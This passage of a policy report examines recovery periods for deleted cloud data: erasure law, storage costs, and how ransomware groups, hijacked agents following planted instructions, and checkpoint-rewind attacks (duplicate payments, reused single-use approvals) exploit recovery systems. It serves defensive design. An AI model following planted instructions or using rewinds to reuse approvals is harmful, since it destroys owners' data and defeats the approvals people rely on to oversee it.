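To prevent this, the shop keeps a list of completed erasures outside the database and repeats them after every restore, before staff or customers can use the system. If the list were in the same database, the restore would return it to its March 4 state, and Ana's entry would be gone. An operator who restores a second copy of the database just to recover a few tables has to either repeat the erasures on that copy too or destroy that copy afterward.

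A list of people who asked for their data to be erased is itself personal data. The shop can reduce the problem by storing customer numbers instead of names and removing each entry once the last backup containing that person's data expires. California's statute allows businesses to keep a confidential record of deletion requests for certain purposes, including complying with the law.

A company that reruns a log of deletions after restoring a backup also has to protect that log from tampering and mistakes. If an agent added 10,000 customer numbers to it by mistake, the next restore would bring those customers' records back and then delete them again. In its inspection form, the Danish regulator Datatilsynet also asks companies how they preserve the integrity of these logs.

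These remedies work better together. A shop could hide the record while it checks the request, erase it through the separate route, and repeat the erasure after any restore. That would probably be enough in the UK and Denmark. To satisfy the Polish regulator, UODO, the shop would also need backups it can edit, or cryptographic erasure if UODO accepts that as deletion.

### If a law required the recovery period

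A legal requirement to keep deleted data could change companies' duties to erase it. Article 17(3)(b) of the GDPR exempts data from erasure if EU or member-state law requires the controller to keep it. Article 28 requires processors to follow the controller's instructions, including an instruction to delete data when the service ends, unless EU or member-state law requires them to keep it.

An EU law could therefore justify a recovery period that a customer didn't want, if lawmakers kept it proportionate. A procurement condition, a technical standard or a US statute would not count under either article. A platform that kept data for one of those reasons would still need a way to erase it when a European customer was legally required to. Even an EU law would be easier to defend if it made an exception for verified erasure requests, because the recovery period is meant to correct mistakes and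 these requests are not mistakes.

### When an agent handles the request

Companies may well want an agent to handle erasure requests, which involves reading messages and searching several systems. According to the ICO, people can make a request in any words, aloud or in writing, to any part of an organization, so "Please get rid of my account" may be enough. An agent that reads every incoming message could spot requests that busy employees miss.

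France's data-protection regulator, the CNIL, fined the consulting company EXTIA €300,000 in July 2026 (*Failure to respect the rights of individuals*, 2026). EXTIA had received 265 erasure requests in 2024 and failed to deal properly with more than three quarters of them. It had not told 166 people what it had done about their requests, though it informed most of them during the proceedings. The company argued that it had deleted many of these people's data automatically, but the CNIL replied that it still had to inform them.

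An agent handling these requests needs some power to delete, and its mistakes would look like legitimate erasures. It might erase the wrong customer when two share a name, or delete invoices that the shop must keep for tax. Someone could also impersonate Ana and ask for her account to be erased. If the agent can use the separate route for legal erasure, these mistakes can be undone only from a backup, and applying the list of erasures to the restored data would delete it again.

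It is safer to split the work between the agent and a person. The agent finds the data, hides it and drafts a reply. The person checks the requester's identity and whether there is a duty to keep the records, then approves the permanent deletion with a credential that the agent can't use. If the agent hides Ana's record on day 5 and the person approves the deletion on day 12, the live copy is gone well before the deadline on day 31, and the last backup expires on day 47.

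Approvals often fail because people see too many of them, but erasure requests are probably too rare to cause that problem at most controllers. Most of those in the EDPB's study had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, and about 70% received fewer than ten a year. Even EXTIA's 265 requests come to about one per working day. Large consumer platforms receive far more and would need to automate some checks, perhaps by having users confirm the request while logged in.

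The agent's reply to Ana also needs checking. If the platform's response doesn't give the date of permanent deletion, the agent may tell her that her data is gone when the platform has only hidden it.

Agents also make their own copies of personal data. The shop's agent may have Ana's details in its conversation history, in its long-term memory or in a checkpoint it saved so it could undo a change. The EDPB recommends that controllers map where they store personal data, and that map should include these copies. Otherwise, a feature the shop installed to reverse its agent's mistakes could keep Ana's data long after the last database backup has expired.

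## Storage costs and the length of the recovery period

A recovery period costs money because the platform has to store data that nobody is using. The cost depends on how much data a customer has and how quickly it changes.

### Estimating the extra storage

If a platform keeps everything a customer deletes or overwrites, the extra storage levels off after one full recovery period:

extra storage = data deleted or overwritten per day × days kept

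For example, an online shop with a 1 TB database that changes by 2%, or 20 GB, each day would need another 0.6 TB to keep 30 days of old data. Suppose the shop also has a 1 TB scratch store for temporary files, such as resized product photos, and its software replaces all of them daily. Keeping those for just seven days would take another 7 TB. The temporary files matter least, but they would need almost 12 times as much extra storage as the database.

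Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists standard file storage at about $0.02 per GB per month, and Google charges the same for soft-deleted files. The shop's bill for the scratch store would rise from $20 to $160 a month. Database history costs more per gigabyte. Neon's *History window* prices the log that point-in-time recovery needs at $0.20 per GB per month, so 600 GB would cost $120 a month.

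AWS counts a full copy of the data as well as the daily changes, but subtracts a free allowance equal to the disk space the customer has reserved for databases in that region. AWS's *Demystifying Amazon RDS backup storage costs* gives this estimate:

chargeable backup = data + (days kept × daily change) − reserved disk space

If the shop has reserved 1 TB, it pays for 600 GB, or $57 a month at the Singapore rate of $0.095 per GB that AWS quoted when it published the guide. If it has reserved 1.5 TB, it pays for 100 GB, or $9.50 a month.

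The percentage increase in storage depends on how long data usually lasts before someone deletes or replaces it:

extra storage ÷ live storage = recovery period ÷ average life of the data

The shop's database changes by 2% a day, so its data lasts 50 days on average, and a 30-day recovery period adds 60% to its storage cost. The scratch files last one day, so a seven-day period adds 700%. *Managing Cloud Storage soft delete at scale* (Noer and Roth, 2024) gives the example of a Google customer that stores 1 million GB and deletes 100,000 GB a month. Seven days of soft deletion adds 2.3% to its storage bill. Noer and Roth say an increase of a few percent is common, but a file deleted after one hour would cost 169 times as much to store, because Google charges for that hour and then for another 168.

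#### When the estimate is too low

Snapshots save whole blocks of data, so changing one row can mean keeping everything stored beside it. Suppose each block holds 80 rows and the shop changes 2% of its rows, scattered at random. The share of blocks with at least one changed row is:

1 − 0.98⁸⁰ ≈ 80%

Thirty daily snapshots could then need 24 TB rather than 0.6 TB. But most changes are probably to recent orders that are stored close together, so the true figure should be much lower.

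A test that AWS ran in late 2021 suggests that counting changed rows can greatly underestimate backup storage. Every day, a script inserted, updated or deleted rows equal to 10% of a small Oracle database, and AWS kept the snapshots for 31 days. By a rough calculation, the changed rows totaled about 190 GiB, but AWS recorded 824 GiB of chargeable backup. AWS doesn't explain the difference, though it warns that random changes make snapshots larger. Measuring a week of real backups would give a customer a more reliable estimate than counting changed rows.

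### What lowers and raises the bill

Copy-on-write storage helps most with small edits to large files. Zhou, Mohoney and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos*, changed 4 KiB in each of sixteen 128 MiB files. Two of the systems they tested copied every file in full, writing 2 GiB to protect 64 KiB of changes. Two others copied only the affected blocks. One of these, their own system, Chronos, made the changes more than 4,000 times faster than either system that copied whole files.

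Agents often make small changes. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) found that each step of an agent's work on software repairs changed about 0.005% of the data in its workspace, or 500 KB for a 10 GB workspace. But the files that agents edit are often small too, which limits the savings from sharing unchanged blocks between versions. When Dong and colleagues replayed real edits to files of 128 to 256 KiB, this sharing cut the data written to disk by a little less than half.

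Google's file storage keeps a full copy of each overwritten file. If the shop's agent saves a 100 MB spreadsheet 50 times a day, seven days of old versions take up 35 GB, even if each save changes only one cell.

Keeping several full backups can also make storage expensive even when the price per GB is low. Railway charges $0.015 per GB per month for the storage behind its point-in-time recovery, with no separate fee for the feature. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* explains that the service keeps the last four weekly full backups, as well as daily changes and the log. For the shop's database, the full backups alone would take 4 TB before compression, which would cost $60 a month. Railway compresses them, and if that halved their size, they would cost $30.

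Keeping fewer old copies saves money too. Railway also offers copy-on-write snapshots, with daily ones kept for six days, weekly ones for a month and monthly ones for three months. About 13 snapshots can therefore cover three months, but the older ones are further apart. If the shop finds after eight weeks that an agent deleted its reviews, the nearest good snapshot may have been taken almost a month before the deletion.

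Colder storage, meant for rarely read data, is much cheaper. Google's archive class costs about $0.0012 per GB per month, a seventeenth of the standard price. But customers can't move a file there after deleting it, because Google Cloud's automatic rules can't change the storage class of soft-deleted files. Only files that were already in cold storage when they were deleted get the lower price.

Cold storage also has minimum charges. In an example from Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing*, a customer deletes 1,000 GB after 60 days from a class with a 90-day minimum and pays for all 90 days. A recovery period doesn't necessarily add to the bill, because Google reduces the early-deletion charge to reflect the time a file spends soft-deleted. A 30-day recovery period would cover the 30 remaining days this customer had to pay for anyway.

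Keeping a whole server recoverable costs more than keeping its changes. According to AWS's *Amazon RDS for PostgreSQL pricing*, a customer who stops a database no longer pays for computing time but still pays for backups and all reserved disk space, including any that is empty. A host that kept deleted databases as stopped servers would have similar costs. If it also kept their network addresses, so that restored servers worked without changes elsewhere, it couldn't give those addresses to other customers.

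### Slower databases and agents

Keeping old versions can also slow a system down. Chronos lets many agents work on separate branches of the same data by storing several versions of a record and picking the right one for each query. Zhou and colleagues measured slowdowns of 1.12 to 1.75 times compared with ordinary databases, with smaller slowdowns for read-only work. At 1.75 times, a database that normally handles 1,000 transactions a second would handle about 570. A platform that just delays the destruction of a deleted volume avoids this slowdown, because nobody is querying the volume.

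When agents save their work often, the way a system saves and restores it can greatly affect running time. Dong and colleagues replayed 12 recorded runs in which agents tried several repairs and backed out of the ones that failed. Two existing systems saved and restored a whole virtual machine each time, which took up 42% and 46% of the total running time. DeltaBox saved only what had changed since the last checkpoint, while the agent was waiting for the language model's next response, and this added 1% to 2% to the running time. These agents saved and restored their work about 27 times per run, so an agent that rarely goes back would lose less time under any of the systems.

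*BranchBench* (2026) describes single agents creating thousands of branches to try out different changes. *Git4Data* (2026) reports a test in which 1,000 agents worked at once, each on its own branch of a database. Creating the branches used few resources compared with the computing and disk activity of the agents' work.

But keeping deleted branches for a week is affordable only if the platform stores them efficiently. Suppose agents create and delete 1,000 branches of the shop's 1 TB database each day, changing 100 MB in each. Keeping only the changes for seven days would take 700 GB and cost $14 a month at Google's standard file price. Keeping full copies would take 7,000 TB and cost $140,000 a month.

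### When providers advise turning it off

Cloud companies that promote soft deletion also tell customers when not to use it. Google Cloud recommends storing temporary files in buckets without it. Its examples include query results that software can regenerate, workloads with millions of deletions a day, and data whose loss would not affect production. Microsoft suggests a separate account, with soft deletion off, for files that programs often overwrite, since old versions raise the bill and slow file listings. For everything else, it recommends keeping deleted data for at least seven days.

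Noer and Roth advise customers to ask how valuable their data is, what other copies exist and how much protection they can afford. For companies with too many buckets to check by hand, they offer a script that finds buckets where soft deletion raises the bill by more than a chosen percentage, such as 20%, and can turn off soft deletion for them. This is risky because the script measures how often files are deleted, not how valuable they are. A bucket of signed contracts that staff revise every day could exceed the limit as easily as a bucket of thumbnails.

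AWS tells database customers to keep backups for the shortest time that meets their recovery point objective, which is the limit they set on how much recent data they could lose. But how much they could lose doesn't depend on how long they keep backups. The retention period determines how late someone can notice a mistake and still undo it. A shop whose backups limit losses to five minutes of data may keep those backups for one day or for 35.

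Neon suggests a seven-day recovery window for production databases because people may not notice an error for several days, but the default on its paid plans is one day. Neon's *Which managed Postgres providers include point-in-time recovery without charging extra* recommends a one-day window for customers who only need to undo the last day's accidents, with snapshots for anything older. Snapshots cost $0.09 per GB per month, less than half the price of the log used for point-in-time recovery.

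### How long is long enough?

A longer period catches mistakes that people notice late, but each added day catches fewer of them. A period is worth paying for if:

*p* × *L* × *s* > *C*

Here *p* is the yearly chance of a destructive mistake, *L* is the loss if the data is permanently gone, *s* is the share of mistakes that the customer can undo only because of the recovery period, and *C* is the yearly cost of the recovery period. *s* excludes mistakes noticed too late and those that the customer's own backups would have fixed.

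The example below uses the shop's database. The costs come from the formula for extra storage, and everything else is an assumption:

- The chance of a destructive mistake is 5% a year.
- Losing the data for good would cost the shop $100,000.
- The shop's own backups would work half the time.
- The shop notices 70% of mistakes within 48 hours, 90% within seven days, 97% within 30 days and 99% within 90 days.

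For a seven-day period, *s* is half of 90%, or 45%, so the expected saving is 5% × $100,000 × 45% = $2,250 a year.

| Recovery period | Expected saving per year | Cost per year at $0.20 per GB per month | Cost per year at $0.02 per GB per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | $1,750 | $96 | $10 |
| 7 days | $2,250 | $336 | $34 |
| 30 days | $2,425 | $1,440 | $144 |
| 90 days | $2,475 | $4,320 | $432 |

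At the higher price, which Neon charges for up to 30 days of history, seven days is the best of the four periods. Extending the period to 30 days would save another $175 a year but cost another $1,104. At the lower price, the same extension costs $110, so it is worth having. Ninety days is too long at either price.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the loss were $1 million, 30 days would be worth paying for even at $0.20. The case for a week is less sensitive to the assumptions, since even at the higher price it pays for itself if the yearly chance of a mistake is above 0.75%.

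For the scratch store, however, seven days of protection costs $1,680 a year. If regenerating the files costs $500, soft deletion wouldn't be worth it even with an agent wiping them once a year.

A 30-day recovery period is much easier to justify for whole databases and volumes than for the history of changes inside them. Keeping that history costs money every month, even if nothing goes wrong, while keeping deleted databases costs nothing until someone deletes one. If the shop deletes a 1 TB database once a year, keeping it for another 30 days costs about $20 at Google's standard file price and about $200 at Neon's price for history.

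#### Weekends and monthly routines

Averages don't show the effect of days when nobody is at work. Suppose an agent deletes a database at 6 p.m. on the Thursday before Easter, and the staff return at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, 111 hours later. A 48-hour recovery period would have ended on Saturday evening. A seven-day period would leave them 57 hours to find out what happened and restore the data, which should be enough unless the only person with permission to restore it is on vacation. A 30-day period would leave them more than three weeks.

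A 48-hour recovery period is long enough for a production database that customers use all day, because someone will complain about the missing data. It is much less suitable for a payroll archive or other data that people rarely open. A period of two working days would have protected the shop over Easter until Wednesday evening, but a platform with customers in many countries would have to know each country's holidays.

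Monthly routines are a reason to make the recovery period slightly longer than 30 days. If an agent deletes the shop's supplier records just after the billing run on January 1, staff may not miss them until the next run on February 1, 31 days later. A 35-day period, the longest that AWS offers for automated database backups, would cover this.

A 90-day recovery period protects data that people use once a quarter and accounts that nobody has checked for a while. In the forum thread *Postgres and Redis volumes deleted from an active project*, a Railway customer returned in August 2026 after their subscription had lapsed and found both of their volumes gone. One held the only copy of their automated workflows. Railway had removed the volumes sometime after the May billing period, so a 30-day recovery period might not have been long enough, but 90 days probably would have been. For personal data,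 though, a period this long can delay erasure well past the time the law allows.

### Who pays

Google, Microsoft and Neon charge by the amount of old data they keep, so customers who delete and overwrite the most pay the most. This is fair in one sense, but a mandatory recovery period would make them pay to keep data they were trying to get rid of. Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* shows how customers can incur this cost without choosing to. Google turned on soft deletion for existing buckets in March 2024, stored the first seven days of deleted data free until the end of August, and then began charging anyone who had not turned it off.

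Supabase charges a flat monthly fee for point-in-time recovery, which its *Manage Point-in-Time Recovery usage* lists as $100 for seven days, $200 for 14 and $400 for 28. At Neon's price, seven days of history would cost $28 a month for the shop and 28 cents for a 10 GB database that also changes by 2% a day. Supabase's fee is cheaper only for a database that changes by more than about 71 GB a day. If a law required point-in-time recovery and platforms charged a flat fee for it, the smallest customers would pay far more than their data costs to store. Supabase's Pro plan does include a cheaper alternative, daily backups for seven days.

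Some vendors include a short recovery period in the price and charge for a longer one. Neon's free plan includes six hours of history, up to 1 GB. According to Railway's *Pricing Plans*, the company keeps old versions of a customer's software for 24 hours on its free plan and 15 days on its most expensive one. A minimum period would force vendors to give free users more protection and either absorb the cost, raise other prices or offer less for free.

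Offering a recovery period would be harder for small providers than for large ones, because part of the cost is engineering, which is about the same however many customers a provider has. If building a reliable recovery period takes $50,000 of engineers' time, that comes to $100 per customer for a provider with 500 customers and $1 per customer for one with 50,000. Ready-made software can reduce the work. Abdelwahab says that Railway built its delay on Temporal, a system for running long processes that survive crashes, although its engineers still had to connect it to their own database and host machines.

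A provider that runs its own machines also needs spare disks. Railway keeps a deleted volume on the host machine for 48 hours, so a customer who replaced a 1 TB volume every day would take up 3 TB. Railway has counted deleted volumes toward a customer's limit, which protects the host from this but also stopped some customers from creating new volumes.

Providers that rent storage from a larger cloud company may pay for the same protection twice. Instaclustr already kept its customers' backups for seven days. When it deleted an expired backup, Google's soft deletion, which is on by default, would have kept it for another seven days, so customers would have paid for 14 days of storage. If a law applied separately to Instaclustr and Google, Instaclustr could no longer turn off Google's soft deletion to avoid the extra week.

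## How attackers exploit recovery systems

Criminals who hold data for ransom have little leverage over a company that can restore its own data, so many look for the backups and destroy them before making a demand. Recovery systems can also help attackers, because they keep data that its owner tried to delete and can return an agent to an earlier state in which it has no record of what it has done since.

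### Intruders who destroy the copies

Microsoft's *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025) describes a criminal group's attack on a large company. The group took over an administrator account that had no second login factor and made itself an owner of everything the company kept on Azure. It copied the company's data to its own servers, then deleted snapshots, backups and whole storage accounts. Storage accounts were the group's main target in every one of its Azure attacks that Microsoft investigated. Deleting a storage account also stops soft deletion from protecting the files in it.

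Some deletions failed at first because the company had set resource locks, which block deletion, and immutability policies, which stop people from changing or deleting stored files. The group's owner access let it remove the locks and several of the policies and continue deleting. Where policies remained, it encrypted the files with a new key and deleted the key. That didn't work because Azure keeps deleted keys recoverable for a mandatory period. Microsoft doesn't report whether the group also tried to delete the key permanently, but the company advises customers to block deletion before that period ends.

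*M-Trends 2026* (2026), a report from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, describes similar attacks. In one, intruders broke into the servers that managed a company's backups, found the passwords for its cloud accounts there and deleted millions of backup files. In another, the backups survived because they were on immutable storage, but the intruders deleted the settings that connected them to the backup software. The company needed lengthy help from the vendor before it could start restoring its data.

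Vendor surveys suggest that most ransomware groups try to reach their victims' backups. Veeam (2025), which sells backup software, surveyed 1,300 organizations, 900 of which had suffered an attack in the previous year. According to Computer Weekly's *Data resilience critical as ransomware attacks target backups*, 89% of attacks targeted the backup repository, and the attackers changed or deleted about a third of the repositories they targeted. A survey from early 2024, summarized in Halcyon's *Data Backups Targeted in 94% of Ransomware Attacks* (2024), found that 67% of victims with compromised backups paid the ransom, compared with 36% of those whose backups were safe. Some of that gap may exist because companies with poorly protected backups were also less prepared in other ways.

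It is less clear whether recovery is improving. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) reports that 66% of victims whose data was encrypted used backups to recover, up from 54% a year earlier, and 48% paid the ransom. But Compare the Cloud's *93% of IT Leaders Say Immutable Backups Are Critical for Ransomware* reports a survey in which only 39% of victims recovered at least three quarters of their data, down from 57%. Both can be true, since a company may use its backups and still recover only part of its data. All these figures come from companies that sell defenses, and none shows how often agents were involved.

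An attacker may not need to steal an administrator's account if an agent already has the necessary access. When an agent reads a web page or document that contains planted instructions, it may follow them using its owner's permissions. Storm-0501 had to work through several accounts and devices before it could delete backups, but an agent may have had that power since it was set up. There is some evidence that criminals use the AI tools they find. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes a credential-stealing program that looks for AI tools on a victim's machine and has them search for configuration files. This program steals credentials rather than deleting data, and Kutscher adds that the vast majority of successful intrusions still come from human and systemic failures.

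### Who may end a recovery period early

A recovery period still protects against most mistakes even if an agent's token can both delete a volume and end the period. An agent that deletes the wrong volume usually treats the task as finished, so it has no reason to send a second request ending the recovery period. PocketOS's agent sent only the deletion request. The exceptions are cases where the deleted volume still gets in the agent's way, for example because it counts toward a storage limit.

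Let *q* be the chance that whoever deletes the data also ends its recovery period, and *n* the share of deletions that the owner notices in time. Then:

share of deletions the owner can undo = (1 − *q*) × *n*

If we assume that the owner notices 90% of deletions within the recovery period and that agents end the period early after 5% of their mistakes, the owner can undo 85.5% of those mistakes. A competent attacker will end the period every time, so the owner can undo almost nothing. A recovery period that the agent's own credential can cancel therefore protects against mistakes but not against attacks.

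The simplest remedy is to require a separate credential for permanent deletion, one that the agent can't reach. The agent's everyday token can then make only reversible deletions. This stops a hijacked agent from permanently destroying data, but it doesn't stop an intruder who takes over the administrator's account. Mandiant therefore recommends recovery systems that don't depend on the company's main login system. The company then has to maintain a second set of accounts, and in an emergency it may find that the only person with the password has left the company.

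Requiring two people to approve a permanent deletion protects against one stolen account or one malicious employee. But after its takeover, Storm-0501 gave itself a way to sign in as almost any user, so it could probably have supplied both approvals. At least one approver needs to use a separate login system. Requiring a second approval also slows deletions, and a business with one employee can't meet the requirement.

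A platform can also delay changes to the recovery settings. If an agent sets the recovery period to zero, the platform could notify the owner at once but wait seven days before applying the change. The notice is as important as the delay, because an intruder could often wait out the seven days if nobody read it. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the median time between a break-in and its discovery was 14 days, according to Kutscher. For the online shop with 1 TB of temporary files that its software replaces daily, a one-week delay in turning off soft deletion would cost about $33.

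Immutable backups work even if nobody reads a message. The research firm Omdia uses the term "absolute immutability" for backups that nobody can change or delete, including top administrators and attackers who have the company's passwords. SecurityBrief Asia reports that 93% of the technology leaders Omdia surveyed called this critical, but only 16% said they had it. Object First, which published the survey, sells such storage. But the company must keep and pay for everything in the backup until a set date, including data it stored by mistake or is later obliged to erase.

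Restoring a system from a perfect copy can still let the attacker back in. Mandiant warns that intruders hide ways of regaining access in the tools and templates that companies use to rebuild their systems. It recommends restoring into an isolated environment and checking the result before reconnecting it, which lengthens recovery.

### Deleted data that outsiders can still read

Attackers can steal data that a platform keeps after deletion. The best-documented example is GitHub, which stores a project together with its forks, the linked copies that other developers make. *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub* (Leon, Truffle Security) shows that if a developer saves a password in a fork and then deletes the fork, outsiders can still reach the password through the original project. Leon checked three popular repositories belonging to a large AI company and found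 40 working API keys that developers had left in deleted forks.

The same thing can happen when the owner deletes the original project. After Leon warned a technology company that it had published an employee's private key, the company deleted the whole repository, but Leon could still read the key through someone else's fork. GitHub's documentation describes this behavior, so it is a design choice. Most users probably don't know about it. In IT Brew's *Watch out data from deleted GitHub repositories might remain online forever* (2024), Truffle Security's chief executive said that people tend to assume a fork is a completely separate copy.

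In *How I Scanned all of GitHub's "Oops Commits" for Leaked Secrets*, Brizinov searched for changes that developers had tried to remove from public projects since 2020 and found thousands of passwords and keys that still worked. One gave administrator access to every repository of Istio, networking software that many large companies use. Istio's developers quickly revoked it after Brizinov reported it.

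A recovery system can keep deleted data without leaving it readable. On Google Cloud, nobody can read a soft-deleted file until someone restores it, whereas GitHub left deleted material readable by strangers with no end date. But an intruder with permission to restore files can restore and then read them. The added exposure depends on how long the company would otherwise have kept the data. If a shop keeps order records for two years, a 30-day recovery period adds about 4% to what an intruder could find. If it deletes scans of customers' passports after one day, the same period leaves 31 days' worth of scans instead of one.

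Platforms can limit this risk by requiring a separate credential for restores and telling the owner about each one. The agent then can't repair its own mistakes, and a restore has to wait until the person with the credential is available.

### Deletions that can't wait

A recovery period that nobody can shorten protects best against attackers, but it also prevents the owner from destroying data in an emergency. For example, an agent might save a shop's payment key in a file that outsiders can read. If the platform keeps every deleted file for 30 days, the owner can't get rid of the key by deleting the file.

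Deletion is the wrong remedy for leaked passwords and keys, however. Leon and Brizinov both advise revoking a leaked secret, because someone may already have copied it. Once the payment service stops accepting the key, any copies are harmless. The argument against a fixed recovery period is therefore much stronger for information that nobody can revoke, such as a patient's diagnosis or the address of someone hiding from a violent partner.

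Soft deletion that makes a file unreadable at once stops a public leak nearly as well as permanent deletion would, which eases the conflict between keeping data recoverable and removing it. But it doesn't satisfy a legal duty to erase the data or protect the data from an intruder who could restore it. Those cases need a narrow exception that allows immediate permanent deletion, and how well the recovery period resists attack depends on who controls that exception.

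| Who can end the period early | An agent's mistake | A hijacked agent | An intruder with full administrator rights | An urgent, legitimate deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, with its own token | Usually recoverable | Not recoverable | Not recoverable | Immediate |
| A person with a separate credential | Recoverable | Recoverable | Recoverable only if the intruder can't get that credential | As soon as someone can reach that person |
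| Two people, one using a separate login system | Recoverable | Recoverable | Usually recoverable | Slower, and difficult for very small firms |
| Nobody | Recoverable | Recoverable | Recoverable, unless the intruder can delete the whole account | Impossible, though the owner can block access |

For most live data, a separate credential seems the best compromise, because it stops the agent with little extra work and still allows urgent deletions. A period that nobody can shorten makes more sense for the few backups that the company couldn't survive losing.

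### Storage that the owner can't empty

A fixed recovery period could also let an attacker run up a company's storage bill. The incident reports and surveys above include no such case, so this risk is an inference from how platforms charge. Suppose an intruder, or a faulty agent, uploads 10 TB of junk to the shop's file store every day for ten days before the owner notices. By then, at Google's standard price, the shop has spent about $370 storing it. Permanently deleting the junk would stop the charges, but if the platform has to keep it for another 30 days, the shop pays a further $2,000.

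Immutable storage could make this much worse. An attacker who locked those 100 TB for ten years would leave the shop with a bill of about $240,000. Platforms should therefore limit both how much data an ordinary credential can store and how long it can lock that data.

Quotas limit storage costs, but the platform must decide what to do when a customer reaches one. Hermes Agent discards its oldest checkpoints. Besides its 500 MB limit, it keeps at most 20 per project by default, according to *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026). This limits disk use, but a long series of harmless edits can push out the last good copy, whether or not an attacker planned it. LangGraph and Cline, two other tools for building or running agents, set no default limit, so old copies remain, but storage use can keep growing.

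When deleted data reaches the quota, refusing new uploads is safer than erasing the old copies. A legitimate business may then be unable to save new orders, much as some Railway customers couldn't create new volumes. An early warning and a quick way for a person to raise the limit would reduce that problem.

An intruder could also store stolen records or illegal images in the shop's account. The shop would delete them, but a strict recovery period would keep them on the platform, and with absolute immutability nobody could remove them early. Blocking access would stop the files from spreading, but holding them might still be unlawful. The platform could let two of its staff remove specific files in response to a legal demand. This would take staff time, because they would need to verify each demand and tell the account's owner where the law allows. Attackers might otherwise use forged demands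 to get good data destroyed.

### When a restore repeats a payment

Restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint can cause harm even if the restore works perfectly, because it does not undo the agent's payments and messages. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) describes two kinds of attacker who could exploit this. One is an outsider who controls a service the agent uses and crashes the agent just after an irreversible action. The other is an insider who deliberately rewinds the agent.

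In the outsider's attack, an agent sends Bob $500 and then asks a service that Bob controls to confirm receipt. The service returns a faulty response, the agent crashes, and its software restores it to a checkpoint from before the payment. The agent then pays again. The bank can use a payment's unique reference to spot repeats, but the restored agent has no record of the first reference and generates a new one. The bank therefore processes both payments, and Bob receives $1,000.

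In the insider's attack, an employee reuses a single-use approval. The employee gets a manager's permission to delete one customer's data, and the agent deletes it. The employee then restores the agent to its state just after the approval and tells it to delete a different customer's data. The agent still holds the approval and has no record of having used it.

Zheng and colleagues tested both attacks with simulated services. All ten runs with a restore led to a duplicate payment, and none of the ten runs without one did. Reusing an approval worked in both attempts when the approval service checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed every time when the service kept a list of used approvals. The tests were small and used one fairly weak model, Qwen3-32B, but a better model would probably not solve the problem, since the restore removes the information it would need.

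Larger experiments by Wu and colleagues support this. They built 96 test tasks involving payments, messages and changes to online resources, and forced a failure between each action and the agent's record of it. When the agent acted first and recorded the action afterward, recovery went wrong in 90 tasks. When it recorded the action first, recovery went wrong in 93, because the agent could skip a payment it had recorded but never made. The researchers caused every failure at the worst moment, so these figures don't measure how often such errors happen in normal use. In 1,735 runs of ordinary benchmark tasks, they found an unrecorded outside effect in only 2.3%, mainly because few of those tasks used outside services.

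A restore can also make an old security scan misleading. In one of Wu and colleagues' attacks, an agent removed malicious code from a project, and the project passed a security scan. A restore brought back the infected files but left the scan result in place, and the agent released the project as safe. Repeating security scans after every restore would prevent this but would take some time.

To prevent repeated payments, the company needs a record of completed actions that the restore doesn't rewind. *ACRFence* proposes software that sits between the agent and outside services and keeps such a log. After a restore, a second language model compares each new request with the log. If the agent tries the same payment under a new reference, the software returns the original response without paying again. If the recipient has changed, it blocks the request until someone explicitly approves a new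 course of action. Zheng and colleagues haven't yet built or tested this. The second model could make mistakes, such as blocking another $500 payment that the shop does owe, and an attacker might be able to fool it.

A simpler method is to base each payment's reference on the invoice number, so that a restored agent generates the same reference and the bank can recognize the repeated payment. Invoices that the shop pays in installments would need an extra rule.

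Restoring an ordinary database can cause the same problem. Zheng and colleagues cite a user's report that a single-use token reappeared in Vault, a program for storing secrets, after someone restored a snapshot. If the shop restores its database to 14:07, payments it made at 14:30 disappear from its records and an agent may send them again. As with its list of erasures, the shop should keep its lists of payments and used approvals outside the database and protect them from tampering. An intruder could trigger duplicate payments by deleting entries, or stop the shop from paying its suppliers by adding false ones.

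## What existing rules require and how a new requirement could be written

The law already requires many companies to back up their data. That duty usually falls on the organization that uses the data, and it doesn't require the platform storing the data to make deletions reversible.

### What is binding now

Four laws come closest to the subject. DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, covers banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*. NIS2 is a broader EU cybersecurity law for organizations it classes as essential or important. The EU's AI Act has special rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk. In the US, the security rule under the health-privacy law HIPAA binds health-care providers, health insurers and companies that handle patients' data for them.

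| Provision | Whom it binds | Backups | Restore tests | Human override of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA, Articles 11 and 12 | Financial companies | Required | Periodic, plus a yearly test of recovery plans | Not covered |
| NIS2, Article 21, and its 2024 implementing regulation | Essential and important organizations, with detailed rules for cloud providers and some others | Required | Regular, under the detailed rules | Not covered |
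| AI Act, Article 14 | Makers of high-risk AI systems | Not covered | Not covered | Required, but not yet in effect |
| US health-data rule, section 164.308 | Health organizations and companies that handle their data | Required | Expected, unless the organization documents why they aren't reasonable | Not covered |

None of these provisions requires a platform to keep data recoverable for a set time after a customer deletes it.

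DORA, published on the EU's law website EUR-Lex, requires a financial company that restores backups on its own systems to use systems physically and logically separate from the original. A bank whose only backups were in the same volume as its data, as Crane believed his were, would struggle to comply. The company must also check restored data for consistency, including any records rebuilt from outsiders' copies, as Crane rebuilt his from payment histories and emails.

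DORA regulates cloud hosts mainly through their contracts with financial companies. Article 30 requires the host to help when an incident involves its service, either free or at a price agreed in advance. Crane waited about two days for Railway to recover his data. A bank in his position would have had a contractual right to help, but Article 30 sets no deadline for it. If the service supports a critical or important function, the host must also test its contingency plans. A bank could demand a recovery period when negotiating the contract, but it isn't required to.

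Article 21 of NIS2 (EUR-Lex, 2022) requires organizations to take measures that include backup management and disaster recovery, in proportion to their size, their risks and the cost. An implementing regulation (European Commission, 2024) gives the details for cloud, data-center and managed-service providers, among others. These providers must keep complete copies, including configuration data, outside the original system's network and far enough away to survive a disaster at the original site. They must also regularly check the copies, test restoring them and document the results.

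GitLab would have discovered its empty backup folder if it had followed these rules. But they let each provider decide how long to keep copies, based on business and regulatory requirements, and they don't give customers a right to have a deletion undone. A host that keeps good off-site copies in case of fire or equipment failure could probably comply and still tell a customer who deleted the wrong volume that the data was gone.

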